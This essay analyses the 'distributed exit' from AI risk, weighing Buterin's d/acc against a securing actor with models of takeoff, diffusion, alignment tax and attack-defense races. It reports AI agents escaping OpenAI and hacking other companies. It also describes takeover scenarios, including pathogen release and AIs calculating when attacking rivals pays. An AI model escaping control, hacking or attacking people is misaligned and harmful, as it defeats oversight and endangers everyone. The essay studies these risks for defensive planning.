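# The conditions for a distributed exit from AI risk

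## What a distributed exit from AI risk is and what it depends on

A distributed exit from AI risk is a way to get safely through the arrival of very powerful AI while many actors hold it. Safety comes from the defenses these actors build and the checks they place on one another. The rival idea is a securing actor, which is one company, state, coalition or AI system that makes the world safe by controlling what everyone else can do with AI. Much of the thinking behind the distributed route comes from Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, whose essay *My techno-optimism* (2023) launched a programme called d/acc.

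The frontier is the most capable AI at a given time, including unreleased models. A developer can keep a model's weights (its trained parameters) on its own servers and sell access to the model, or it can publish the weights, which makes the model open-weight. Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model, and the developer cannot withdraw copies that others have downloaded. Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend. An aligned system can still cause harm, because it does what a terrorist wants if a terrorist controls it.

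### Misuse and loss of control

The terrorist's case is an example of misuse, which is harm that people cause with AI. Loss of control is harm from AI that acts against the intentions of those who run it. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), an introduction written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that AI progress does not stop at the human level and is likely to lead quickly to superintelligence, meaning AI that substantially surpasses people in every capacity. It also argues that such a system would very likely pursue goals, and very likely the wrong ones. Those goals could be dangerous without being hostile because, as Buterin explains, almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and with protection from interference, and people both occupy the resources and might interfere.

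Events in 2026 illustrated both dangers. Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026) recount in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that by March Anthropic had a model, Mythos, with the hacking ability of a nation-state. In May, AI agents began breaking loose inside OpenAI. They reached the internet, and in July they were hacking other companies. Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien oppose building superintelligence at all, which shapes their account, but a reader can accept that the incidents happened without sharing that view.

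Misuse and loss of control call for different strategies. Misuse becomes more likely as more people have powerful AI, while loss of control becomes harder to survive when one system has so much power that nothing else can oppose it.

### Existential security and three ways to reach it

A plan that holds both dangers down for ten years only postpones the problem. Existential security is a lasting state in which the risk of an AI catastrophe from which humanity cannot recover is negligible. The standard is strict because small risks add up. If the chance of catastrophe is p each year, the chance of surviving n years is (1 − p)^n, so a one percent annual risk leaves about a 5 percent chance of surviving three centuries. Convergence Analysis, a research group that studies AI scenarios, suggests requiring an expected time to failure of several hundred or several thousand years. It also wants humanity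 to keep its options open, because a permanent tyranny could meet a standard based only on survival. Nuclear deterrence does not provide existential security because it works only while every nuclear power behaves more or less rationally.

Convergence Analysis borrows the term "theory of victory" from military strategy. A theory of victory describes an end state and a plausible way to reach it, in enough detail for people to know what to do. The group compares three such theories.

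Under a moratorium, countries agree not to develop AI beyond some threshold. If the agreement holds, nobody builds a dangerous system. But every party has a strong reason to cheat, and enforcement requires controlling access to computing power worldwide, which would take unprecedented coordination.

An "AI leviathan" is a single well-controlled AI system, or an agency equipped with one, that enforces a monopoly on advanced AI. Bertrand Russell suggested a similar approach to nuclear weapons shortly after Hiroshima, in which the United States would use its temporary monopoly on the bomb to impose disarmament on others, by war if necessary. A leviathan would solve the enforcement problem that a moratorium faces. But everything would depend on the first such system having the right goals, and people might be unable to undo mistakes made in setting it up.

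The remaining candidate is defensive acceleration, in which governments and developers use advanced AI to build defenses faster than anyone can build attacks, and defense keeps its advantage indefinitely. Unlike nuclear weapons, which can only deter other nuclear weapons, AI can also repair software flaws and design vaccines. Convergence Analysis judges this route plausible but hard. Companies that follow profit will not favor defense on their own, and it is often unclear in advance whether a technology will help attackers or defenders. If the plan also needs an international agreement to hold back offensive AI, it faces the same difficulties as a moratorium. The group therefore thinks defensive acceleration may work better as a complement to another theory of victory than alone.

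A distributed exit is a demanding version of that third end state, in which many parties have the AI itself as well as the defenses, so nobody's safety depends on the goodwill of a leading country. In a less demanding version, one country with a large technological lead could, in principle, develop the defenses and share them.

### The origin and claims of d/acc

Buterin published his essay in November 2023 as a response to the "techno-optimist manifesto" of the investor Marc Andreessen. He agreed with Andreessen that technology has done enormous good, but he did not believe that the pursuit of profit would lead to the right technologies. He also objected that too many AI safety plans meant "giving a small group of people extreme and opaque power". His programme, d/acc, is to speed up technologies that favor defense and spread power. The "d" can stand for defense, decentralization, democracy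 or differential.

The two aims belong together because of the offense-defense balance, which is how hard it is to make an attack compared with how hard it is to stop it or limit its damage. Buterin argues that Switzerland can leave great power to its cantons partly because mountains make the country hard to invade. Where attack is easy, he expects a war of all against all and then rule by the strongest. The defenses he proposes in place of mountains include cleaner indoor air, vaccines that local facilities can make, hardened operating systems and tools that help people judge what is true.

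Buterin traces the principle to differential technology development, an older proposal to advance protective technologies ahead of dangerous ones. In *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, Nielsen (2023) praised Buterin's essay for taking that proposal seriously, but noted that markets tend to undersupply safety and that Buterin had not specified how to change them. In his follow-up, *d/acc* (2025), Buterin conceded that avoiding central points of control gets in the way of many ordinary business models, and he looked to new ways of funding public goods.

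The follow-up also addresses the objection Buterin found most compelling, that if human-level AI is three years away and superintelligence three years beyond that, there is no time to build all these defenses, so somebody has to slow the dangerous work too. His first answer is legal liability for harm. If that proved too weak, he would support a hardware-based pause, in which industrial AI chips would run only with new signatures each week from three international bodies. Withholding the signatures could cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two. He calls both measures stopgaps, because a task that needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop five years later. The 2025 version of d/acc therefore already includes a short moratorium, much as Convergence Analysis had recommended.

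### The argument over AI 2027

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published AI 2027, a scenario in which superhuman AI arrives within a few years. In its darker ending, a superintelligence that has spread its factories across the planet releases a dozen engineered pathogens in mid-2030 and kills almost everyone. In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin (2025) did not dispute the dates but challenged the hidden assumption that the leading AI gains godlike powers while everyone else's defenses stay roughly the same. Yet the same scenario includes cures for cancer and aging by 2029. If the strongest AI can cover forests and fields with factories by 2030, he reasons, the second-strongest can fit buildings with sensors, lamps and air filters. If so, people can influence in advance whether the leading AI is able to kill everyone else.

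The objection is strong as a test of the scenario's consistency but weaker as a forecast, because the cures may come from the leading AI itself. A city that depends on that AI for its medicine has no independent defense against it. Buterin partly allows for this by making his case depend on conditions that include local control of physical security. He also calls his arguments speculative and says they grow stronger the longer superintelligence takes to arrive.

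He favors slowing the development of superintelligence because he thinks ten years is safer than three, and thirty safer than ten. He thinks a treaty on the most advanced hardware is probably the least intrusive way to do it. He also wants AI capability to spread so that no one gets too far ahead, and he considers blanket hostility to open-weight models increasingly risky. But he explicitly declines to call faster progress at the frontier good merely because it happens in the open.

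This is a shift from 2023, when Buterin worried that a balance of power among many AIs was "an inherently unstable equilibrium". He cited Ethereum, where the share of the network running the most popular software, Prysm, had fallen from above 70 percent to under 45, but only because people worked at it. He doubted that anyone could restore a balance once AIs were stronger than humans. The two positions are consistent if people must deliberately maintain the balance, starting before AIs become stronger than humans. By December 2026 he was opposing "Plan C", in which safety-minded laboratories take a lead and then press for a worldwide halt. According to EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026), he objects that such a race would centralize decisions and deepen mistrust.

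### Four conditions

What would a distributed exit need in order to work? The conditions come out of asking how it could break.

A distributed exit could fail if one developer pulls far ahead of the rest during takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. In a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, Buterin explained that this risk depends on how AI capability grows. If all AIs grow exponentially at the same rate, an actor with twice its rival's capability still has twice as much years later, but if growth is faster than exponential, a small lead widens. The worst case is a sudden step, in which whoever finds some powerful new technique uses it to find all the others first. A distributed exit therefore needs a takeoff that is slow, taking years, and continuous, without large jumps.

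A distributed exit needs fast diffusion as well as gradual progress. Diffusion is the spread of AI capability to other developers and to users, especially users who have something to defend. If a company improved its models steadily for years without sharing them, or a government reserved them for its army, rivals would fall behind, and hospitals, power companies and software maintainers would face new attacks with old tools.

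A securing actor has to align only one system or a few, but once strong AI is widespread, every developer near the frontier has to align its own, including developers that are rushed or poorly funded, unless the others can contain the failures. Much therefore depends on the alignment tax, which is the extra time, money or lost performance involved in making a system aligned. The tax has to be low enough for all of these developers to bear. If it is high, those who skip alignment gain an advantage over those who don't, and sooner or later one of them loses control of a powerful system.

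Perfectly obedient AI would still follow bad orders. With enough users, some will attempt mass harm, even if very few people want to cause it. For each attack that AI makes easy, defenders must have the resources to stop it or limit the damage by the time the attack is widely available.

All four conditions are about avoiding catastrophe. Meeting them would not guarantee people a meaningful role afterwards. Buterin feared in 2023 that even in a stable world with many superintelligent AIs, the AIs would keep humans as pets.

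### The case for a securing actor

Opponents of d/acc mainly argue that good defenses against most attacks are not enough if a single weapon exists that is cheap, catastrophic and impossible to stop. One candidate is mirror life, organisms built from mirror-image versions of ordinary biological molecules, against which existing immune systems might be of little use. Defenders have to cover every route an attacker could choose. The risk also grows with the number of groups able to build such a weapon. If a thousand groups could build one, and each had a one in ten thousand chance of releasing it in a given year, by malice or accident, the chance of at least one release would be about 10 percent a year. Deterrence has so far restrained a handful of nuclear states, but it offers little against a thousand groups, some of them suicidal or anonymous. On this view, someone has to reach the dangerous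 capability first and keep it from everyone else, and the resulting concentration of power is necessary for survival.

In December 2026, US agencies and several large technology companies urged a rapid change of the cryptography that protects computer networks. In *AI #197*, Mowshowitz (2026) saw this as a reminder that AI will gain abilities nobody planned for. He wrote that some could have terrifying consequences, especially if closed American models did not have a large lead.

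Buterin answers that the danger often starts at the center. He thinks an AI catastrophe is most likely to come from militaries, which governments tend to exempt from their own rules. A securing actor would also have to keep its AI aligned indefinitely, with no outside power left to correct it. If computing keeps getting cheaper, central control would become harder, because an authority that began by watching a few data centers would eventually have to watch laptops.

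## How takeoff, diffusion, alignment and defense combine

A distributed exit needs all four conditions, but how much it needs of each depends on the other three. If AI improves slowly, a rival that trails by a year is still close behind, but if AI improves fast, the same delay leaves the rival too far behind to catch up. A hundred developers pose a serious danger if nobody can stop a failing system, but the danger is much smaller if the other developers nearly always can. Simple models make these trade-offs precise enough to debate, although nobody can yet estimate the numbers with confidence.

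### How large a lead is

Suppose the capability of the best AI doubles every D months, and a rival follows the same path L months later. In those L months the leader doubles its capability L/D times, so it is ahead by a factor of 2^(L/D). For some invented lags and doubling times, the leader's advantage looks like this:

| Rival's lag | Doubling every 12 months | Doubling every 6 months | Doubling every 2 months |
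|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.2 times | 1.4 times | 2.8 times |
| 6 months | 1.4 times | 2 times | 8 times |
| 12 months | 2 times | 4 times | 64 times |

The speeds of takeoff and diffusion affect the leader's advantage only through the ratio L/D, the lag between developers divided by the time capability takes to double. A twelve-month lag with yearly doublings and a two-month lag with two-month doublings both leave the leader twice as capable as its rival. If progress speeds up sixfold, diffusion between developers must also speed up sixfold to keep that advantage from growing.

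The formula also shows why, as Buterin told 80,000 Hours, a small lead widens when growth is faster than exponential. When D is constant, a given lag always leaves a rival behind by the same factor. When D keeps shrinking, six months contain more and more doublings. In one simple curve of this kind, capability is proportional to 1/(T − t), where t is the current date and T is the date at which the curve would reach infinity. A rival that is L months behind then trails by a factor of 1 + L/(T − t). With an illustrative lag of six months, the leader is 1.1 times as capable five years before T, twice as capable six months before, and seven times as capable one month before, even though the rival has not slowed down. Real capability cannot become infinite, so such a curve can only describe part of a takeoff, but that part may be enough to determine who is in charge.

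The lag between leaders and followers can also change. In an essay summarized by the cryptocurrency news outlet ForkLog, Buterin names two forces that used to keep it short. Bureaucracy and internal conflict slow down large organizations, which holds back the leader. Ideas also reach followers when specialists change jobs and competitors take products apart. He thinks globalization, automation and proprietary systems have weakened both forces.

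History is almost the only evidence on how much power a given factor confers. Kokotajlo (2019) argued that any of the great powers of 1910 could have taken over Africa, Asia and South America if the other great powers had not resisted, so a lead of about thirty years in the industrial era would have been enough to take over the world. If AI resembles the Industrial Revolution run 10 to 100 times faster, the equivalent lead is 0.3 to 3 years. This follows from the L/D rule, with both quantities divided by the same number. Kokotajlo later wrote, in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, that one of the key arguments in the original post was importantly flawed, and he offered an improved version. The range of 0.3 to 3 years is best read as a rough analogy.

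### How many actors can fail

Alignment and defense enter a different calculation, the chance that at least one developer causes a catastrophe in a given year. If each of N developers has a chance p of causing one, and their failures are independent, that chance is 1 − (1 − p)^N. With p at 1 percent, an invented figure, the yearly risk is about 5 percent with five developers and 63 percent with a hundred. The case for a securing actor is based on this rise in risk with the number of developers.

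But developers in a distributed world can also stop one another's failures. If the others contain a failure with probability q, the risk from each developer falls from p to p(1 − q). With p at 1 percent and q at 99 percent, again as an illustration, a hundred developers run a combined risk of about 1 percent a year, the same as a single actor with p = 1 percent whom nobody can contain. When p is small, the two arrangements are equally risky if N(1 − q) = 1. To match the single actor, five developers would have to contain 80 percent of failures, a hundred 99 percent, and a thousand 99.9 percent. Diffusion raises N, so defense has to improve along with it to keep the risk from rising.

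The comparison depends on how careful the single actor is. If a well-run international project has a yearly failure chance of only 0.1 percent, the hundred developers need to contain 99.9 percent of failures to do as well. If the single actor is a rushed military program with a yearly failure chance of 5 percent, they need to contain only 95 percent. A high alignment tax can raise p by leading developers to cut corners. If p rises from 1 to 3 percent, the share of failures that slip through has to fall by two thirds to compensate.

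Matching a single actor's risk would also fall well short of existential security, because a risk of 1 percent a year means an expected wait of about a century before catastrophe. In the same invented example, a hundred developers would extend the expected wait to a thousand years by containing 99.9 percent of failures. To match that, a single actor would have to cut its own chance of failure to 0.1 percent a year and keep it there, with nobody outside to contain a failure.

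The formula has two weak points. Failures may be correlated, in which case developers with the same flaw fail together and few are left to contain the damage. q is also unlikely to be the same for every developer. If the others contain 99.9 percent of the failures of 99 trailing developers but only half of the leader's, the total yearly risk is about 0.6 percent, and the leader accounts for more than four fifths of it. Kokotajlo (2025) similarly argues in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* that misalignment may be tolerable in weaker AIs but not in the most powerful ones. The size of the lead therefore also matters for containment, because q for the leader's system is likely to fall as 2^(L/D) grows.

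The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein see more benefit in having many AIs. They suppose that each new power-seeking AI has a 10 percent chance of sharing humanity's values. If one AI defeats all the others, humanity has a 10 percent chance of a friendly ruler. If a large population of AIs survives, about a tenth of them are on humanity's side, and people might also gain influence by joining coalitions, as small states do. They tentatively prefer the large population, but concede that long wars between AIs could kill human bystanders, and that a high enough chance of such wars would reverse their preference. In the terms used above, p is 90 percent in their example, so the outcome depends almost entirely on q, and they do not show that the friendly tenth could contain the rest.

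### A race between attack and defense

Whether others can contain a powerful AI depends partly on whether the first AI able to disable its rivals does so before any rival can protect itself. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein built a model to examine this.

The first AI begins its takeoff at time zero. In their usage, takeoff ends when an AI is acting on its own goals and is able to plan an attack or a defense. The AI then needs some further time, the attack time, to prepare and carry out an attack that would permanently disable an unprotected rival. A second AI begins its takeoff later, after a lag. It needs the same takeoff time, and then some defense time to protect itself. The attack comes at

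takeoff time + attack time,

and the defense is ready at

lag + takeoff time + defense time.

Takeoff time appears in both sums, so it cancels. The attacker wins if attack time < lag + defense time.

Under this inequality, the defender can survive only if the attack time exceeds the lag and the defense time combined. It loses if either one alone is longer than the attack time, even if the other is zero.

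Nobody knows these times, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein show how to work with probabilities. In one of their illustrations, someone expects a lag of months, an attack time of days, and a defense time about half the attack time. That person assigns a probability to each of the six orderings of the three quantities. The orderings in which the attacker must win add up to 92 percent. Either side could win in the remaining 8 percent, so 92 percent is a lower bound on the probability that the attacker wins.

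Another illustration gives each quantity a normal distribution. The lag averages 15 days, the attack time 30 and the defense time 3, with standard deviations of 3, 3 and 1. Lag plus defense time minus attack time then averages −12 days, with a standard deviation of about 4.4. The attacker wins only if this total is above zero, which has a probability of about 0.3 percent. If the lag instead averages 60 days and the attack time 6, the attacker is almost certain to win. The result depends overwhelmingly on how the lag compares with the attack time.

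Takeoff time cancels in Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model, a result they contrast with an example from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In his example, one project leads by six months. It takes nine months to get from human-level AI to the point where the AI drives most of its own improvement, and three more to reach strong superintelligence. The leader finishes in month 12, while its rival does not reach the nine-month stage until month 15. Bostrom concludes that the lead is decisive. This acceleration makes no difference in Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model because, as they acknowledge, the winner is whoever finishes first, however strong each side is. If a stronger attacker is more likely to succeed, the shape of takeoff matters, and a slow takeoff could be useful.

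Takeoff speed also matters in another way, because more capable AIs plan faster. In an invented example, an attack takes 30 days, a defense takes 10, and the defending rival starts 15 days after the attacker. The defense is ready on day 25, five days before the attack. If both sides work ten times faster, the attack takes 3 days and the defense takes 1, but the rival still starts 15 days late and isn't ready until day 16. It loses, even though defense is still three times faster than attack. It would have survived if the lag had also shrunk tenfold, to 1.5 days. In this model, a faster takeoff is survivable if diffusion between developers speeds up to match.

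More defenders help, because an attacker that wants to be the only survivor has to beat each of them. If it had a 92 percent chance of beating each defender, and the contests were independent, it would have only a 43 percent chance of beating all ten. It would also have to divide its resources among ten attacks. But real contests would not be independent. A single attack could defeat ten rivals that run the same software and are all six months behind the attacker.

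An AI that could win might still decide not to attack. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein extend the model by letting each AI weigh the value of winning, failing and leaving its rival alone. With made-up scores of 1 for a victory, 0.5 for leaving the rival alone and 0.4 for a failed attack, an AI does better by attacking if its chance of victory is above (0.5 − 0.4)/(1 − 0.4), or about 17 percent. If retaliation lowers the score of a failed attack to −4, the threshold rises to 90 percent. An AI that is unsure whether it is in the lead has another reason to prefer defense, because a rival may be about to strike first.

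Buterin relies on the same logic in his response to AI 2027. He argues that an AI that already holds a powerful position has much to lose, so a high chance of even partial failure would discourage it from attacking. If so, a defense can deter attacks that it could not fully stop. Such deterrence does little against an AI that is about to be shut down anyway.

The model also leaves out bargaining. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein defend the omission by arguing that rivals would have reasons to hide their strength, and that a weaker AI that made concessions could not trust the stronger one not to attack later. They also assume that a completed defense stops every later attack. They did not design the model for a conflict between AI and humanity, which they expect to look more like a conventional war. A distributed exit has to protect people, hospitals and power stations as well as rival AIs, so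 the inequality is more useful for finding points of disagreement than for predicting an outcome.

### Whether a six-month lead is decisive

Kokotajlo reposted Buterin's response in July 2025 with detailed annotations. He agreed that a rival company with an aligned AI could, in principle, prepare against any particular weapon quickly enough. But he expected the leading companies to have merged with their competitors or driven them out of business by then. He also thought takeoff would be so fast that a six-month lead was probably too big for such a defense to work. The stronger AI might sabotage the defenders' countermeasures or think of a strategy they had missed.

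Kokotajlo would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the frontier throughout the takeoff. With an illustrative doubling time of two months, that would cut the leader's advantage from 8 times to 2.8 times. At least one of those companies would also need an aligned AI, and he expected the alignment tax to set a careful company back by more than three months. If he is right, the companies close enough to resist the leader would be the ones that skipped alignment.

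Tom Davidson, who studies AI takeoff, replied that six months seems short compared with the years it would take to roll out physical infrastructure and take over the world. He thinks Buterin's argument should make people more hopeful about a world in which only one laboratory solves alignment. The argument is also a reason not to merge the laboratories into a single project, since a merger would remove the rival that might provide the defense.

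In terms of the inequality, Davidson and Kokotajlo disagree about the attack time. Davidson expects it to be long, because the attacker needs factories, robots and control of territory, while Kokotajlo fears the attacker could take shortcuts. But slow construction also delays the defender, who has to fit air filters and harden power grids. A slow physical world protects the defender only if the attack time exceeds the defense time by more than the lag. Suppose an attack takes 36 months and the lag is 6 months. A defense that takes 24 months is ready in month 30, before the attack. A defense that takes 36 months is ready in month 42, six months too late because of the lag.

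Defenders can improve their position by starting before the takeoff, since each month of work done early shortens the defense time by a month. Slow progress gives them time to start early, but they may not use it. In a comment on Kokotajlo's post, Eliezer Yudkowsky asked people who think gradual progress will keep defense ahead why nobody had built an AI that talks people out of AI-induced psychosis before such psychosis appeared.

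Several obstacles to a quick victory do favor Davidson's side. In *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, pimpale defines such an advantage as the ability, and the plausible political will, to stop everyone else from developing stronger technology while continuing to develop one's own. A new weapon may need physical experiments, and secrets may leak to other countries in the meantime. The weapon may fail when an army first tries to use it, and the victim may still be able to retaliate with nuclear weapons. During the American nuclear monopoly, which lasted years, several hawks urged a preventive war, as Russell had, but the idea never got beyond a strategy exercise. Eisenhower was appalled by the number of deaths it would involve. The precedent is reassuring about elected governments, but much less so about a misaligned AI, which might not care about the deaths.

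Kokotajlo also distinguishes surviving a first strike from winning the war that follows. France might harden its electricity grid against a superintelligent hacker and still lose to an army of robots built by the American and Chinese economies. He grants that events would probably be messier than the sudden extinction in AI 2027, but he thinks the stronger AI would have the better position and more skill. The dispute here is about growth after the first attack fails, and the lead-ratio formula supports his view unless the defenders can grow as fast as the attacker.

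Neither of them estimated how long the fastest successful attack would take, and the answer depends on it. Six months is a short time to build an industrial base but a very long time to write malicious software. Since an attacker can choose its method, the defender has to worry about the fastest one available.

### Whether defense must hold in every domain

If the attacker can choose its method, it can also choose its domain. In the 80,000 Hours interview, host Rob Wiblin raised with Buterin an argument by the computer scientist Wei Dai, which extends the worry about a single unstoppable weapon to whole fields of research. Dai argues that AI will speed up research in many directions at once, and that humanity would have to be very lucky for every one of them to favor defense.

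Buterin replied that domains where defense is strong can make up for those where it is weak. Cannons made castles useless, yet he was not sure that physical warfare as a whole favors attackers more than it did a thousand years ago. Nuclear weapons make this example doubtful, because the threat of retaliation, rather than any ability to stop them, is mostly what has prevented their use. He was more cautious about the transition than about the end state. Rapid jumps in technology upset military balances and tempt people to exploit the change, and he did not know how much room for error there would be.

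Strong defense in one domain can make up for weak defense in another only if an attack has to get through both. Two examples with invented, independent probabilities show this. Suppose first that there are five kinds of attack, any of which could cause a catastrophe alone, and defense has a 95 percent chance of holding against each. The chance that it holds against all five is 77 percent. Making four of the defenses perfect raises this only to 95 percent, because the fifth can still fail. Now suppose a single attack has three steps, such as breaking into a laboratory's network, making a pathogen and spreading it, and each step has a 50 percent chance of working. The attack succeeds 12.5 percent of the time. If better cybersecurity cuts the first step's chance to 5 percent, the attack succeeds 1.25 percent of the time, even with no improvement in biological defenses.

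A well-defended domain therefore protects a weakly defended one when an attack has to pass through both. Buterin's best example is cybersecurity. Fixing it would make disasters in which an AI hacks its way to power much less likely, but it would not stop a person who already owns a laboratory and knows how to use it. Wei Dai's argument still applies to any weapon that someone can make and release without passing through a well-defended domain.

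Dependence between domains can also work against the defender. A failure in cybersecurity, for example, could disable the air filters and sensors meant to stop a pathogen. In his response to AI 2027, Buterin says biological defenses succeed only if the leading AI does not control local security forces, cannot hack everyone's defenses at once, and does not persuade people that defending themselves is unnecessary. If each condition independently had a 90 percent chance of holding, the chance that all three hold would be 73 percent.

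Wiblin suggested that biology might be the weakest domain, because people can patch a computer almost as soon as someone finds a flaw but cannot rewrite the human body. In response, Buterin proposed placing machines between people and the threat, and both saw promise in general measures such as air purification. Such measures can strengthen a weak domain directly because they protect against many attacks without anyone having to predict which one will come.

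Defense may not be an option against some weapons. Buterin would rather "armor the sheep" than hunt the wolves, and Kokotajlo agrees where there is a choice. But he points out that societies deal with murder by catching murderers, because giving everyone body armor would not be feasible. He favors governing AI development through international coordination, which he thinks could work even if attackers generally have the advantage. Governments would then have to agree on who may build AI that makes it easy to produce weapons defenders cannot counter.

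## Whether AI takeoff is slow and continuous enough

A distributed exit needs a takeoff slow enough for defenders to prepare and continuous enough that no developer leaps ahead of the others in a single step. These are separate requirements, though people often discuss them as one. The evidence from 2026 supports continuity much better than slowness.

### Slow and continuous

A takeoff can be slow without being continuous, as it would be if ten years of little change had one overnight jump in the middle. It can also be continuous and still too fast for defenders. Suppose capability doubles in twelve months, and each later doubling takes three quarters as long as the last. The first five doublings take about three years and the next five take less than nine months, although no single step looks dramatic. A city that needs a year to fit its public buildings with air filters could finish the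 job three times during the first five doublings, but if it started at the beginning of the next five, AI would become 32 times as capable before the work was done.

In 2018 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano defined a "slow takeoff" as one in which world output doubles within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. At 3 percent annual growth, output doubles about every 23 years, so even a slow takeoff would be a faster economic change than any in history. The definition, which can be checked against economic statistics, distinguishes a world that gets some warning from one in which very powerful AI arrives in a nearly normal economy. Defenders could have little time even in a slow takeoff, because the one-year doubling could follow soon after the four-year one.

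Economic output is also a late indicator. A company can use a new model to speed up its own research months before it sells the model. As Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could see one sudden step, at Mythos, and otherwise an unchanged pace. Including the unreleased models shows a sustained speed-up. Progress that is gradual inside a company can therefore reach everyone outside it, including most defenders, as a jump.

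### The research feedback loop

The main reason to expect a fast takeoff is that AI can help make better AI. Models write code and run experiments, the experiments lead to better algorithms, and the algorithms make the next models more capable. People call this recursive self-improvement (RSI), but some apply the term to any use of AI in AI research and others only to research without humans. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) avoids the dispute by asking when the loop would produce a self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that AI progress keeps speeding up even if nobody adds researchers or computing power.

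Their model tracks algorithmic efficiency, which rises when developers need less computing power to train an AI system of a given capability. By one simple measure, the training needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, had fallen by a factor of 700 by 2026. Each gain in efficiency usually makes the next one harder, because researchers find the easy improvements first. But it also makes AI more capable, and more capable AI helps researchers find more improvements.

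Write A for algorithmic efficiency, C for AI capability and Ȧ for the amount by which efficiency improves in a year. An elasticity ε is the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1 percent change in another. The acceleration sustains itself if

ε(Ȧ, A) + ε(Ȧ, C) × ε(C, A) > 1.

The first term is the direct effect of past progress on new progress. The product is the effect through AI, where better algorithms make models more capable and those models help with research. The total has to exceed 1 because the growth rate is the yearly improvement, Ȧ, divided by A. If doubling A more than doubles Ȧ, the growth rate rises.

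Suppose the direct term is 0.4 and capability rises in proportion to efficiency. If 1 percent more capability yields 0.5 percent more research progress, the total is 0.9, and each doubling of efficiency lowers the growth rate by about 7 percent unless someone adds researchers or chips. If it yields 0.7 percent more, the total is 1.1, and each doubling raises the growth rate by about 7 percent. With these invented figures, a moderate change in how useful AI is to researchers determines whether the takeoff fades or keeps accelerating.

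The direct term has been well below 1 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, so companies have needed ever more researchers to keep up the same pace. Historical estimates for software and AI algorithms are also too low for progress to accelerate without help from AI. Eth and Davidson (2025) argue in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that the loop through AI could overcome these diminishing returns if AI automates the research.

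Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated how close the loop was to sustaining itself by September 2026. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. In their calculation, acceleration sustains itself if each extra point on the index raises research productivity by at least 15 percent. Engineers' reports of how much AI helps them imply a gain of around 9 percent per point since coding agents appeared. That is clearly below the threshold, but it is an average over a period in which the gain was rising, and it relies on engineers' judgments of their own productivity.

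### Experiments as a bottleneck

Researchers need computing power to test their ideas. If a company had millions of AI systems doing research but no more chips than before, those systems might spend most of their time waiting for results. How much this would slow progress depends on how much careful thought can replace experiments.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) derives the conditions under which algorithms would improve explosively once AI could fully replace human researchers, with the stock of chips held fixed. In its model, φ is the effect of past progress on new progress, and it exceeds 1 only if earlier discoveries make further proportional gains easier. The parameter λ measures how much progress rises with total research effort, allowing for the waste when many researchers work in parallel. When labor and computing power have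 fixed relative weights, γ is the weight of computing power. The last column uses invented values of 0.4 for φ, 0.8 for λ and 0.5 for γ.

| Research labor and computing power | Condition for explosive progress | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Can readily replace each other | φ + λ > 1 | 1.2, so it is met |
| Intermediate case (Cobb-Douglas) | φ + (1 − γ)λ > 1 | 0.8, so it is not met |
| Both needed, with little substitution | φ > 1 | 0.4, so it is not met |

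The same returns to research lead to an explosion in the first case but not in the other two. A real explosion would stop at some point, even though the equations let algorithms improve without limit.

Forecasters most readily use the Cobb-Douglas case for quick estimates. With equal weights, the pace of progress is proportional to the square root of labor times the square root of experimental computing power. If the number of chips stays the same, adding labor always speeds up progress, but with diminishing returns. For example, nine times the labor triples the pace.

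More labor may not help at all under a strict bottleneck. If every idea needs one unit of labor and one large experiment, and a company already has enough labor for all the experiments it can run, nine times the labor gives no additional progress. To go faster, the company needs more chips or experiments that use less compute.

Whitfill and Wu tried to find out which case is closer to reality by studying how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek changed their mix of staff and computing power between 2014 and 2024, as computing became cheaper relative to salaries. When they counted raw computing power, it appeared to replace labor easily, with an elasticity of substitution of 2.58 (easy replacement is anything above 1). When they instead counted the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its best models, the estimate was −0.10, statistically indistinguishable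 from zero, the value that indicates a strict bottleneck.

The results differ because the best models grew so much that each full-size experiment became more expensive even as computing power became cheaper. The data are too limited to show which of the two versions is right. They consist of 27 yearly observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that each year every company used a third as much computing power for research as for training. Measuring how well small experiments predict the results of large ones would be a better guide. If AI becomes better than people at drawing conclusions from small tests, it could ease the bottleneck without any new chips.

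Whitfill and Cunningham listed further possible limits in a research note for METR (2026) about their work with seven other economists, including shortages of data and of computing power for training or running models. They did not find overwhelming evidence for any of these limits, and said they could not rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most direct evidence about the loop comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5. METR is a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests frontier models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's evaluators were at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29 and together put in the hours of roughly 2.5 full-time employees. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined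 internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. They also saw staff surveys and results for unreleased models, but neither asked for nor received access to those models.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Members of the team disagreed, and METR said a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have been surprising.

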